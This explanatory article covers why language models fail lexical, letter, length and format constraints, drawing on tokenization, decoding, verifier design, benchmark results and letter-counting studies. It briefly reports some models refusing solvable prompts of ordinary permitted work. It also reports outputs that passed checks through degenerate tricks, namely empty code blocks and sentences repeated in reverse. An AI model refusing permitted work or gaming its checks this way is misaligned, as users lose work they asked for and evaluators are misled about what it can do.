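# Lexical, length and formatting constraints that language models struggle to satisfy

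## What are these constraints, and how does a model write text?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. People often add rules about the text's form, such as to avoid a word, leave out a letter, write 200 words, or answer in JSON (a plain-text data format that puts named fields inside curly brackets). A *constraint* is a rule of this kind that a program can check. The program that checks it is the *verifier*, and the *compliance rate* is the share of outputs that satisfy the constraint or constraints.

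Take a request to describe rain in exactly ten words, without the letter e, replying only with a JSON object whose single key is "body". A model might plausibly return this:

```
Here is a description:
{"body": "Soft rain falls on dark roofs, filling silent streets till dawn"}
```

It's a decent line about rain, but it breaks all three rules. "Silent" and "streets" contain an e, the sentence has eleven words, and the introduction means that the reply as a whole is not JSON. Replacing "silent streets" with "roads" would fix both the letter and the word count, and deleting the introduction would fix the format. A few lines of code can check all three rules by searching for "e", splitting the sentence at the spaces and counting the pieces, and running the reply through a JSON parser.

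### Four kinds of rule

Lexical constraints apply to whole words, such as including "solar", never using "cheap", or mentioning a keyword at least three times. Letter-level constraints apply to the letters within words, and the best-known example is the lipogram, a text that never uses a chosen letter. Length constraints set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Format constraints set how the text is presented, such as in JSON, as bullet points or in all capitals.

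In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) listed 25 such rules and wrote 541 prompts around them. Their test, IFEval, covers all four kinds, and later tests use harder rules. One rule in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) requires three paragraphs with a fixed number of sentences in each and a fixed number of words in each sentence; another forbids using any word twice. *IFHierBench* (2026) has rules on which keys a JSON object must have and how many.

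A single request can also combine several rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives the example of a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter e, has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The three required words contain no e, but the essay can't name its subject because "renewable" and "energy" both do.

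### Tokens

To a person, a text is made of letters and words. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are usually words or pieces of words, and a fixed procedure called the *tokenizer* cuts text into them. A UNC Charlotte teaching notebook runs an ordinary sentence through tiktoken, OpenAI's open-source tokenizer, and gets nine tokens for seven words:

The | perplex | ing | cat | sat | on | the | mat | .

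Most of these tokens include the space before the word. Each token has a number, and the model receives only the numbers. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the text "tiktoken is great!" becomes 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0, where 8251 stands for "ikt". The number 8251 doesn't show which letters are in the token, but it takes experiments to establish whether this is why models make mistakes with letters.

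Developers commonly build a tokenizer's vocabulary by starting with small units and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together in a body of text, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026, *How Long Is a Piece of String?*). Common words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. Because developers train their tokenizers on different text, the pieces differ between models. For example, "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another.

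OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* shows that "red" after a space, "Red" after a space and "Red" at the start of a text are three different tokens, so a rule that bans one word has to ban several tokens. Word counts don't convert neatly into token counts either. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about three quarters of a word, but Roberts and colleagues found an average of only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token for English words picked at random from a dictionary database. A 100-token limit therefore equals roughly 75 words only in everyday prose.

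### One token after another

A language model uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. If "all" comes next, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and "the" now has 0.77. The probability of continuing with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

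The same multiplication works for a text x of any length, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ:

P(x) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n

The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The user's request comes before x₁, so every factor also depends on it. A rule such as "exactly ten words" is part of that request and has no separate term in the formula, so it affects the output only by shifting the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

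A model ends its output by producing the *end-of-sequence token*, which is part of its vocabulary. This token has some probability at every step, and the text ends as soon as the model picks it. The model therefore has no separate control over length. To write ten words and stop, it has to give this token a low probability after each of the first nine words and a high one after the tenth.

*Decoding* is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would follow "So long and thanks for" about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

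Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a description of rain starts with "Soft" with probability 0.6 and with "Dark" with probability 0.4, and that the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "Soft" but 0.9 after "Dark". Greedy decoding takes "Soft" and ends with a text of probability 0.18, while the best text starting with "Dark" has probability 0.36. *Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at once and extending the most probable ones. If it kept two here, it would find the "Dark" text. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture describes greedy decoding as a local maximum and beam search as an approximation to the global one. These are maxima of probability, and the most probable text may well break a length constraint, for example by having eleven words. In their plain forms, none of these three procedures uses a verifier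 to check for this.

### Rules that a program can check along the way

A model writes text one token at a time, so it matters a lot when a violation can be detected. *COLLIE* (2023) provides a useful notation that expresses many constraints as statements about a count at the level of characters, words, sentences or paragraphs. A lipogram without e requires the count of "e" to equal 0, and the ten-word rule requires the count of words to equal 10. Counts like these never fall as a text gets longer, so a program can detect that the text has exceeded a limit as soon as it happens, and adding text cannot undo it. A text that is still short of the required count may reach it later.

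| Rule | What a verifier can tell partway through |
|---|---|
| No letter e | The first e settles it: the text has failed |
| Never use the word "red" | Failure is certain once the word is complete, since "red" may still grow into "reduce" |
| Include the word "solar" | Success once the word appears, failure only at the end |
| Exactly ten words | An eleventh word settles it, but a shortfall shows only at the end |
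| Valid JSON | Many errors show at once, a missing final bracket only at the end |

The letter ban is a *token-by-token* constraint. A text complies if none of its tokens contains an e, so a program can check each token on its own. An exact word count is a *whole-text* constraint. The rain sentence fails because its total is wrong, not because of any particular word.

JSON falls between the two. A program that tracks open brackets and quotation marks can check each new character, but the text must close them all before it ends.

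*ChopChop* (2025) formally defines the running check. The beginning of a text is *completable* if at least one continuation would make the whole text valid. In principle, this also covers rules about the whole text, since an opening of eleven words can never become a ten-word text. But it gives little guidance for such a rule, because every opening of up to ten words is completable. The check allows nearly everything until the tenth word, then forces the text to stop even if it is unfinished.

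Banned words pose a particular problem because a word may span several tokens and the same token may begin many words. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the party game Taboo, compared two ways of enforcing a ban. The cruder method lists forbidden tokens in advance, including any token that shares its beginning with a forbidden word. For the Italian phrase "per la miseria", this blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles, because "per" and "la" mean "for" and "the". The other method lets the model write freely and checks each word against the banned words only once it is complete.

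Even with a letter ban, text that has passed every check so far may not end well. For example, "Six plus two is" contains no e, but the obvious next word, "eight", does. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes this as a general danger of checking one token at a time, because the text can reach a point from which recovery is difficult or impossible.

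Ordinary writing also seldom satisfies whole-text rules by chance. In *Constraints First*, Bonlarron, Kornprobst and colleagues (2023) needed sentences for MNREAD, an eye test. Each sentence had to have 9 to 15 words from a schoolchild's vocabulary, be exactly 59 characters long including spaces, and fill three printed lines. They searched more than three million sentences from 600 children's books and found four that obeyed every rule. They concluded that for rules this strict, it is better to reverse the usual order by building valid sentences first and then having a language model pick the good ones.

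### How models come to follow instructions at all

*Next-token training* comes first. The model is trained on an enormous amount of text, and each adjustment to the model makes the token that came next in the text more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues text well but doesn't reliably follow requests. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure, in which a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old got the reply "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation of the prompt, since lists of exercises look like that.

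*Instruction tuning* continues training on requests paired with good responses, so the model learns to predict the response from the request. Developers often then train the model on preferences, using pairs of responses to make it more likely to produce the one that people (or another model) preferred.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Mathematics problems are the standard training material because their answers are right or wrong, but Jurafsky and Martin note that constraints on keywords, length and format can also be used. Their sample training prompts come from the IFEval benchmark, so models can be trained and tested on the same kind of rule.

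Many current models also have a *reasoning mode*, in which they write working notes before the answer. A verifier normally checks only the answer, so a model can draft a sentence in its notes, count the words and try again without being penalized for the failed drafts.

All of this changes how likely a model is to obey a constraint, but does not guarantee that it will. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that must never write the token "bad". One could collect many of its outputs, discard those that contain "bad" and train the model further on the rest. The token would become rarer, but standard training of this kind never lowers a probability to exactly zero, so any text that was possible before remains possible. A guarantee needs something outside the trained model, such as a decoder that blocks "bad" at every step.

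### Why these rules make a clean test

Checking whether a model followed an instruction to use a funny tone requires a judge. Human judges are slow and expensive, and two of them may disagree. Using a second model as the judge is cheaper, but then the score is only as good as that model. Zhou and colleagues chose verifiable rules to avoid both problems. If the instruction bans the letter e, for example, a program can check the output for it, and anyone who runs the same program on the same text gets the same answer. Vasileva adds that a model acting as judge has trouble with long lists of rules in the same cases where the model under test does.

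Prompts that no text can satisfy can also test the verifiers. Vasileva included 444 of them, such as one that bans the letter e and requires the word "telephone". Fifteen models answered them, and no output passed. A verifier that wrongly passed outputs would probably have passed some of these, but the result doesn't rule out every bug.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that automatic checks have limits. If a rule says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the added asterisks make a simple text match fail, although most people would say the model followed the rule. They therefore also report a looser score, which repeats the check after removing bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. Under this score, "Here is a description:" would not cause a failure in the rain example. The looser score can also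 pass responses that break a rule, since removing a line may bring an overlong text under its word limit.

Verifiers also measure form alone. Ten dull words about rain pass as easily as ten good ones.

The wording of a rule can also affect how often models comply with it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gave six models the same JSON rule in different wordings and checked each reply with the same strict program. The pooled compliance rate was 13.1% when the rule was stated positively and 20.6% when it was stated as something to avoid. For rules about counts, by contrast, the avoidance wording had produced the lowest compliance. The program still checks each reply exactly, but a low compliance rate may partly reflect the rule's wording, and a test that uses only one wording can't show how much.

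## How often do current models break such rules?

Failure rates depend heavily on which rules a test uses and how many each prompt contains. Strong models now rarely fail on IFEval, a 2023 test with 25 kinds of rule. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on IFEval's 541 prompts and passed an output only if it satisfied every rule in the prompt. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 61.6% of the prompts, and GPT-5 passed 95.9%.

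A high score on IFEval could mean that models have learned to follow rules in general, or only the 25 rules it tests. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, made training data by adding IFEval's rules to other instructions.

### Unfamiliar rules

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 rules that are not in IFEval, such as making every third word French, using every standard punctuation mark at least once, or writing two statements for every question. Its 300 prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and each includes one or two of the rules. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench.

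The researchers concluded that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning the models had learned its particular rules. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but some of it may come from harder rules, because the researchers picked rules they expected to be challenging and the two sets were not matched for difficulty.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' independent *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Grok 4.3 still failed about one prompt in six. The flagships of autumn 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) were not in the top three, so either they scored below 82.9% or Artificial Analysis had not tested them.

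Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, published a fuller list of scores in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. This is odd because Claude Opus 4.7 was close to GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability (57 points against 60). Declan Jackson, who works at Artificial Analysis, thinks this is because labs put most of their later training into coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following as well. That may well be true of the field, but it doesn't explain why the Claude models score lower than the other two.

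### Small changes to a prompt

Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to test whether a model that passes a prompt also passes slightly different versions of it. It adds nine variants to each IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add a compatible instruction that isn't scored, and three change either the task or a number in the rule, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes the original prompt and all nine variants.

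GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on the groups of ten. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Some of this drop is expected, since a model has ten chances to fail in each group of ten prompts. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently with probability 0.959, it would pass all ten in about 66% of the groups (0.959¹⁰). It passed more groups than that, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain groups.

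To see how much the variants matter, Dong and colleagues also gave some models the same prompt ten times with random sampling. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten attempts on 85.6% of the prompts, compared with 71.0% for the ten variants. Changing the prompt therefore made the model fail on more prompts than random sampling alone did.

Rewording alone had fairly little effect on GPT-5, which passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups. With added instructions instead of rewordings, the figure was 86.5%. Qwen3-0.6B was much more sensitive to wording and passed the original and all its rewordings in only 41.4% of groups.

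### From one rule to twelve

IFEval and IFBench put at most three rules in a prompt. Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which Vasileva published in August 2026, puts between one and twelve. It has 36 kinds of rule, each with its own verifier.

A generator draws a set of rules at random, fills in values (a word count between 40 and 60, for example), shuffles the order and adds a topic. It discards sets that no text could satisfy, such as exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each. The ranges for the values don't depend on the number of rules, so individual rules don't get stricter as more are added. However, the generator discards about a third of the sets with four rules and about 98% of those with twelve, so the rules in the prompts with the most rules are unusually compatible.

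Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts, including the 444 impossible ones, with no hints about planning and no randomness in the sampling. This produced 369,753 checks. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus were the strongest models in the study, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

The *single-rule rate* is the share of individual rules that the outputs satisfy, and the *all-rules rate* is the share of prompts for which the output satisfies every rule. On the prompts that had a solution, GPT-5.5 had an all-rules rate of 64.2%, Claude 4.7 Opus 49.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.4%. The other twelve models were between 7.2% and 31.6%. These figures average over short and long lists of rules. The all-rules rate fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, six for Claude 4.7 Opus, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other twelve.

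Claude ranks second on this test but far down the list on IFBench. The two tests differ in their rules, the number of rules, and how much room they give models to work, so neither ranking is a general measure of how well models follow rules.

The kind of rule matters at least as much as the model. The table gives the rate for each rule, pooled across all fifteen models, first for prompts containing only that rule and then for all prompts that had a solution.

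| Rule | On its own | Across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Bullet list with an exact number of items | 99% | 67% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| First letters of the sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Leave out a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| Never use a word twice | 47% | 28% |
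| State the text's own word count correctly | 22% | 13% |

Models met exact word counts and exact character counts at most 15% of the time across all prompts. They break some rules that are trivial alone, such as a set number of sentences, about half the time when those rules are combined with others. Compliance with structural rules (counts of words, sentences, paragraphs and so on) fell twice as fast, relative to its starting level, as compliance with lexical rules.

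Vasileva argues that compliance falls most for rules a model has to track throughout the text, and holds up for rules that take one decision, such as including a word. As support, Vasileva compares how often outputs pass a rule with how much partial credit they earn, and finds that compliance tends to decline faster for rules with a large gap between the two. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the gap depends partly on how each program awards credit. A text with three forbidden letters among several hundred gets nearly full partial credit, whereas a missing JSON object gets almost none.

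Pooled over models and rules, the single-rule rate falls smoothly. Vasileva fitted this formula to the prompts with one to eight rules, where k is the number of rules:

single-rule rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

The rate is 72% with one rule, and each further rule multiplies it by 0.922. For eight rules, this formula gives 40.8%, and the measured rate was 40.7%. Vasileva left the rates for nine to twelve rules out of the fit, and the formula predicted them to within 0.2 percentage points on average.

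This is an impressive fit, but to an average of very different models. When each model is fitted separately, the factor is 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus and 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten of the fifteen models did better with twelve rules than their own curves predict.

The all-rules rate falls much faster. It was 70.7% with one rule, 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

### Are the failures independent?

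The pooled numbers don't fit Vasileva's argument that failures are nearly independent, which would make the all-rules rate approximately the product of the single-rule rates. If a model had an independent 41% chance of following each of eight rules, it would follow all eight with probability 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%. The measured rate of 5.7% is about seventy times higher.

Part of the explanation is that the 41% is an average over very different models. With eight rules in the prompt, GPT-5.5 had a single-rule rate of 80.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 12.1%. If failures were independent, GPT-5.5 would satisfy all eight rules 17% of the time and DeepSeek almost never. Averaging this expected rate over all fifteen models gives about 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5. Differences between models thus raise the expected rate from 0.08% to 1.5%, even if each model's failures are independent.

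Differences between prompts have the same effect within a single model. Suppose a model satisfies each rule 90% of the time on half of its prompts and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average rate for a single rule is 60%, which would give 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, for eight rules. But it will satisfy all eight on 43% of the easier prompts and on almost none of the harder ones, or about 22% overall.

Differences in rule difficulty can't fully explain why results vary between prompts. Vasileva found that prompts built from easy rules and prompts built from hard rules had similar all-rules rates when they contained nine to twelve rules. Some failures are refusals, which break most of a prompt's rules at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the solvable prompts that they failed.

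Vasileva's main evidence for independence is that failures on different rules are only weakly correlated. Across 601 pairs of rules, the average correlation was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rules always fail together. The study calculates correlations separately for each model and accounts for the number of rules, so differences between models can't inflate the result. The few high correlations are between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences will fail both an exact sentence count and an acrostic of fixed length, and this pair had a correlation of 0.50.

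So a typical pair of rules is close to independent. But eight rules form 28 pairs, and the small correlations add up. If each rule is satisfied 41% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.067, then under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes, all eight would be satisfied about 0.5% of the time, six times the rate under independence.

Another comparison in the study uses a flawed baseline. Vasileva subtracts the product of the rules' average pass rates from the actual all-rules rate, and finds that the excess shrinks from 26 points with one rule to about 1 point with twelve. But the excess with one rule can't come from dependence between rules. It arises because the baseline uses pass rates averaged over short and long lists, which are far lower than the rate for a rule on its own. With twelve rules, the all-rules rate is only 1.4%, so an excess of about one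 point is a large share of it.

Measurements still clearly show that complete success becomes much less likely as the list of rules grows. But someone with eight rules can't estimate the chance of a model following all of them by raising an average pass rate to the eighth power. That chance could range from nearly zero to quite high, depending on the model and the rules.

### Planning, correcting and trying again

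Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first told the model to plan before writing. Because planning uses tokens, the comparison group got the same token allowance without the instruction. Planning made no consistent difference, and with it GPT-5.5 dropped below half at seven rules instead of eight. The larger allowance alone helped at least DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from three rules to five.

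The second remedy gave the model its own output to check and revise. This raised the all-rules rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The third gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them passed. If a model has a 30% chance on each attempt, at least one of five independent attempts should pass 83% of the time. By this logic, the largest gains in the all-rules rate should have been 51 to 54 points, but they were only 22 to 24. The five texts nearly always differed, yet attempts tended to fail on the same prompts. This is direct evidence that some prompts are harder than others for a given model, as the mismatch between 0.08% and 5.7% also suggests.

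More attempts can still be worthwhile when a program can pick out the good one. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, with three attempts at each prompt, passed more of their groups of ten than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. The gains levelled off at around twelve attempts.

### When two rules conflict

Each of the 444 impossible prompts contains two rules that a model can't satisfy together, so the outputs show which rule it breaks. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, the required words appeared in at least 73% of outputs and the ban held in at most 7%. When a prompt banned digits but required numbers, at least 84% of outputs followed the ban and at most 4% met the requirement. When a prompt asked for sentences that alternate between short and long and also change steadily in length, 56% of outputs alternated and 7% changed steadily.

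Vasileva draws general priorities from this, including that models prefer including something concrete to avoiding something, and that prohibitions beat requirements, but these two conflict. A simpler reading is that models keep the rule they satisfy more often anyway. When each rule is given on its own, models include required words 98% of the time and obey letter bans 47% of the time. They obey the digit ban 99% of the time, against 49% for including numbers that add up to a given total, and they manage alternating sentence lengths 87% of the time, against 52% for steadily changing ones.

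The same explanation fits a result that Vasileva finds surprising. Some prompts banned the letter r and asked for a correctly ordered list of animals such as rabbit, raccoon and raven. Models followed the ordering rule 33% of the time and the letter ban 7%. Vasileva suggests that models protect the rule on which they have spent more effort, but ordering also has the higher pass rate when each rule is tested alone (65%), and the result comes from only three prompts. The outputs don't show whether a model weighed the two rules at all.

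### How a checking program can mislead

Vasileva asked models to put the final answer between two tags so that the checking program could ignore any working notes. Twelve models did so at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 73% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 47%. Without tags, the program checks the entire response, so a correct 50-word answer fails if the model has written 300 words of notes above it. In that case the model has broken the tag instruction but hasn't miscounted words.

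The limit on output length matters for a similar reason. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including their notes, while Claude 4.7 Opus could write 16,384. It ranked second with the higher limit, up from tenth with the lower one. Some of the apparent collapse as rules are added may therefore come from models reaching the output limit.

Even a well-behaved answer can trip up a simple program. In an audit of an earlier version of the test, Vasileva found 5,733 doubtful verdicts among 55,962 failures, or about one in ten. Nearly two thirds involved remarks about the rules themselves. A model would write an essay without the letter j and then add a note explaining that it had avoided "j", which put the letter into the response. (Notes and refusals of this sort also account for some of the lipogram failures in the final results.)

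Markup caused another 892, for example when a model put the first letters of an acrostic in bold and the program read asterisks instead. The final version removes bold, italics and headings before checking. This fixes the acrostics, but a text could now fail an exact character count if it reached the right total only with its asterisks included.

Programs that read structured answers can also make mistakes. One that checked logic puzzles mishandled responses with several JSON objects, and Vasileva estimated that fixing it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on that rule from 15% to 59%. The final results include this fix but not one for the ordering task, where about 27% of the near misses Vasileva sampled were correct lists in a layout the program couldn't read.

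Scoring errors that favour the model are harder to notice because nobody disputes a pass. Of the outputs that passed the rule requiring a set number of code blocks, 82.4% contained empty blocks. Another rule required the sentences' word counts to read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted seven sentences, counted and revised them, and still missed by one word in two places. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

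## Does tokenization explain mistakes about letters?

Older chatbots were notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is tokenization. In the simplest version, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, gives, the model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to learn each token's spelling indirectly from its training text.

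GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) counted 22 different tokens across versions of this word with different capitals, spacing and punctuation. They also found that "apple" takes up 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary. The model has to learn the spelling of each entry separately. Rabe and colleagues argue that this makes learning inefficient, which is a weaker claim than that models can't see letters at all.

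### Letters add up across tokens

Each token always stands for the same letters. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, uses this to show that exact letter counting is possible without ever seeing individual letters. Suppose a text consists of tokens z₁ to zₙ, and write #ₐ(z) for the number of times the letter a occurs in z. Then:

#ₐ(text) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

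The proof takes one line. Every letter of the text lies in exactly one token, so adding up the tokens' counts includes each letter once. For the r's in "strawberry", the sum is:

str | aw | berry → 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

The way a tokenizer splits "strawberry" doesn't change how many R's the word contains. When the word is in capitals after an opening quotation mark, GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into 'S, TR, AW, B and ERRY, which contain 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 3 R's.

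A table listing how many times each letter appears in each token could hold all the letter counts a model needs. GPT-4's tokenizer has about 100,000 tokens, so a table for 26 letters would have about 2.6 million entries, most of them zero. A model could also work out a letter's position, although this takes more work. To find the b in "strawberry", it would need to know that the tokens "str" and "aw" have five letters in total and that the third token starts with b, which makes b the sixth letter.

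So tokenization hides spelling without destroying it. But a table that could exist isn't necessarily one that a model has learned, and a model with the right table could still add badly. Boman therefore proposes three hypotheses to test:

- Accuracy changes when the same word is split into different tokens.
- Accuracy falls as words get longer or the letter occurs more often, even among words with the same number of tokens.
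- Accuracy improves when the correct spelling appears in the text before the answer, and drops when someone corrupts that spelling.

Boman reports no experiments, but other researchers have results that bear on these hypotheses.

### Do mistakes follow the tokens?

If tokenization causes the mistakes, the way the tokenizer splits a word should affect how hard it is to answer questions about the word's letters. Uzan and Pinter (2026) looked for this effect in *CharBench*, using 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They asked seven models, the strongest being GPT-4o, to count how many times a letter appears, count the different letters in a word, or give the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. Models had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't spell out the word first.

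The table shows average accuracy and the correlation between correct answers and three properties of the word. A negative correlation means models make more mistakes as the property increases.

| Task | Average accuracy | Word length | Number of tokens | Length of the token holding the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | −0.21 | −0.05 | – |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | −0.38 | −0.14 | – |
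| Find the first occurrence | 43.6% | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find the last occurrence | 32.4% | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

Questions like "How many r's are in strawberry?" were the easiest kind, and GPT-4o got 89.5% of them right. The best predictor of mistakes on these questions was the number of times the letter appears in the word, with an average correlation of −0.31. The number of tokens had almost no relation to mistakes, with a correlation of 0.01 for GPT-4o.

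This fits the idea that models have trouble adding up, but it also fits guessing. A model that always answered "1" would be right whenever the letter occurs once and wrong whenever it occurs more often, so its mistakes would depend entirely on the true count even though it never counted. Some small models behave much like this. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models with 2 to 9 billion parameters 10,000 counting questions, split evenly between the answers 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance. The Qwen and Gemma base models mostly answered "1", while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly.

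Token length matters more for finding a letter than the number of tokens does. For GPT-4o, the length of the token containing the letter was the best predictor of mistakes on both position tasks (correlations of −0.25 and −0.26). One would expect this if a letter's place inside a long token is hard to recover. However, these correlations don't control for word length, and long tokens tend to be in long words.

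*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) separated word length from token count, using 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the New York Times. Players get seven letters and must find words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include a particular one. Across 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, models found 27.5% of the four-letter solutions but only 3.0% of those with ten or more letters.

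Longer words usually have more tokens, so either word length or token count could explain the mistakes. Tuck and Verma calculated partial correlations, which measure how one property relates to success while the other is held fixed. Among the Qwen models, which all share a tokenizer, the partial correlation with success was −0.399 for word length and −0.004 for token count. Across all three model families, token count had a weak partial correlation with success (−0.110), but this is hard to interpret because the token counts came from Qwen's tokenizer even for the Claude and GPT models.

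The puzzles also test more than spelling, because a model has to come up with a word before it can use it. Models missed "data" 94% of the time, although 91% of human players found it, and this is surely not because models can't spell it. Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour common letter patterns over unusual ones, such as the repeated letters in "papa" and "loll", but they didn't test this. More importantly, none of the 39 configurations ever listed a word with a letter outside the allowed seven, which a model with no access to spelling couldn't have managed.

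In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that tokenization strongly affects accuracy. They gave eight open models English words and random strings of the same lengths. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those, despite being unfamiliar. English words had 3.17 characters per token and random strings had 1.89, so tokenization obscures the letters of random strings less.

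This is decent evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the problem, and that short tokens may help. Their other main piece of evidence is weaker. When models had to give a word's length without reasoning first, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute this to letters hidden inside tokens, but one-token words were the easiest even though all their letters are inside a single token. Words with more tokens are also longer, and the comparison doesn't control for length. Models did better on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but that comparison doesn't control for length either. On average, three tokens hold about six random characters or nine to ten English ones.

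The two versions of the tokenization explanation predict opposite results. If letters are hard to identify inside long tokens, a word of a given length should be easier when the tokenizer splits it into more pieces. If the splitting itself causes errors, more pieces should make the word harder. A near-zero correlation between token count and accuracy could therefore mean that neither effect exists or that they cancel out.

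*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence against the second version. It tested seven models on counting the items in lists of 3 to 15. Random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words did, but all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Qwen 2.5-32B scored 70% on common words and 92% on random strings. Random strings are also more distinctive than ordinary words, which may have helped the models count them.

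At least some counting failures have nothing to do with spelling. Models miscount list items, which are fully visible to them, so hidden letters can't explain those errors. It is also hard to see how tokenization would produce the pattern of errors. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B counted every list of ten items correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, and it often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd.

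All of these studies are limited because they compare words or lists that have all passed through a tokenizer. If tokenization made every word harder by the same amount, the correlations with token count would be zero even though tokenization caused mistakes. Detecting such an effect requires changing the model's input or letting the model write the letters out.

### Writing the letters down first

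A model that writes "s, t, r, a, w" in its working notes turns letters hidden inside a larger token into separate tokens, which it can then use like any other text. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, found reasoning models doing this on practical tasks that depend on individual characters, such as masking digits in a phone number, undoing typing errors and reading a game board drawn in text. They kept the tasks' logic simple so that most of the difficulty would come from reading the characters.

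In one task, models had to work out the final text from a record of keystrokes that included backspaces. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which don't reason before answering, scored 0%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% and GPT-5 scored 100%. In another task, models had to find all the differences between two pictures made of characters. GPT-4 scored 0.04 out of 1, and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

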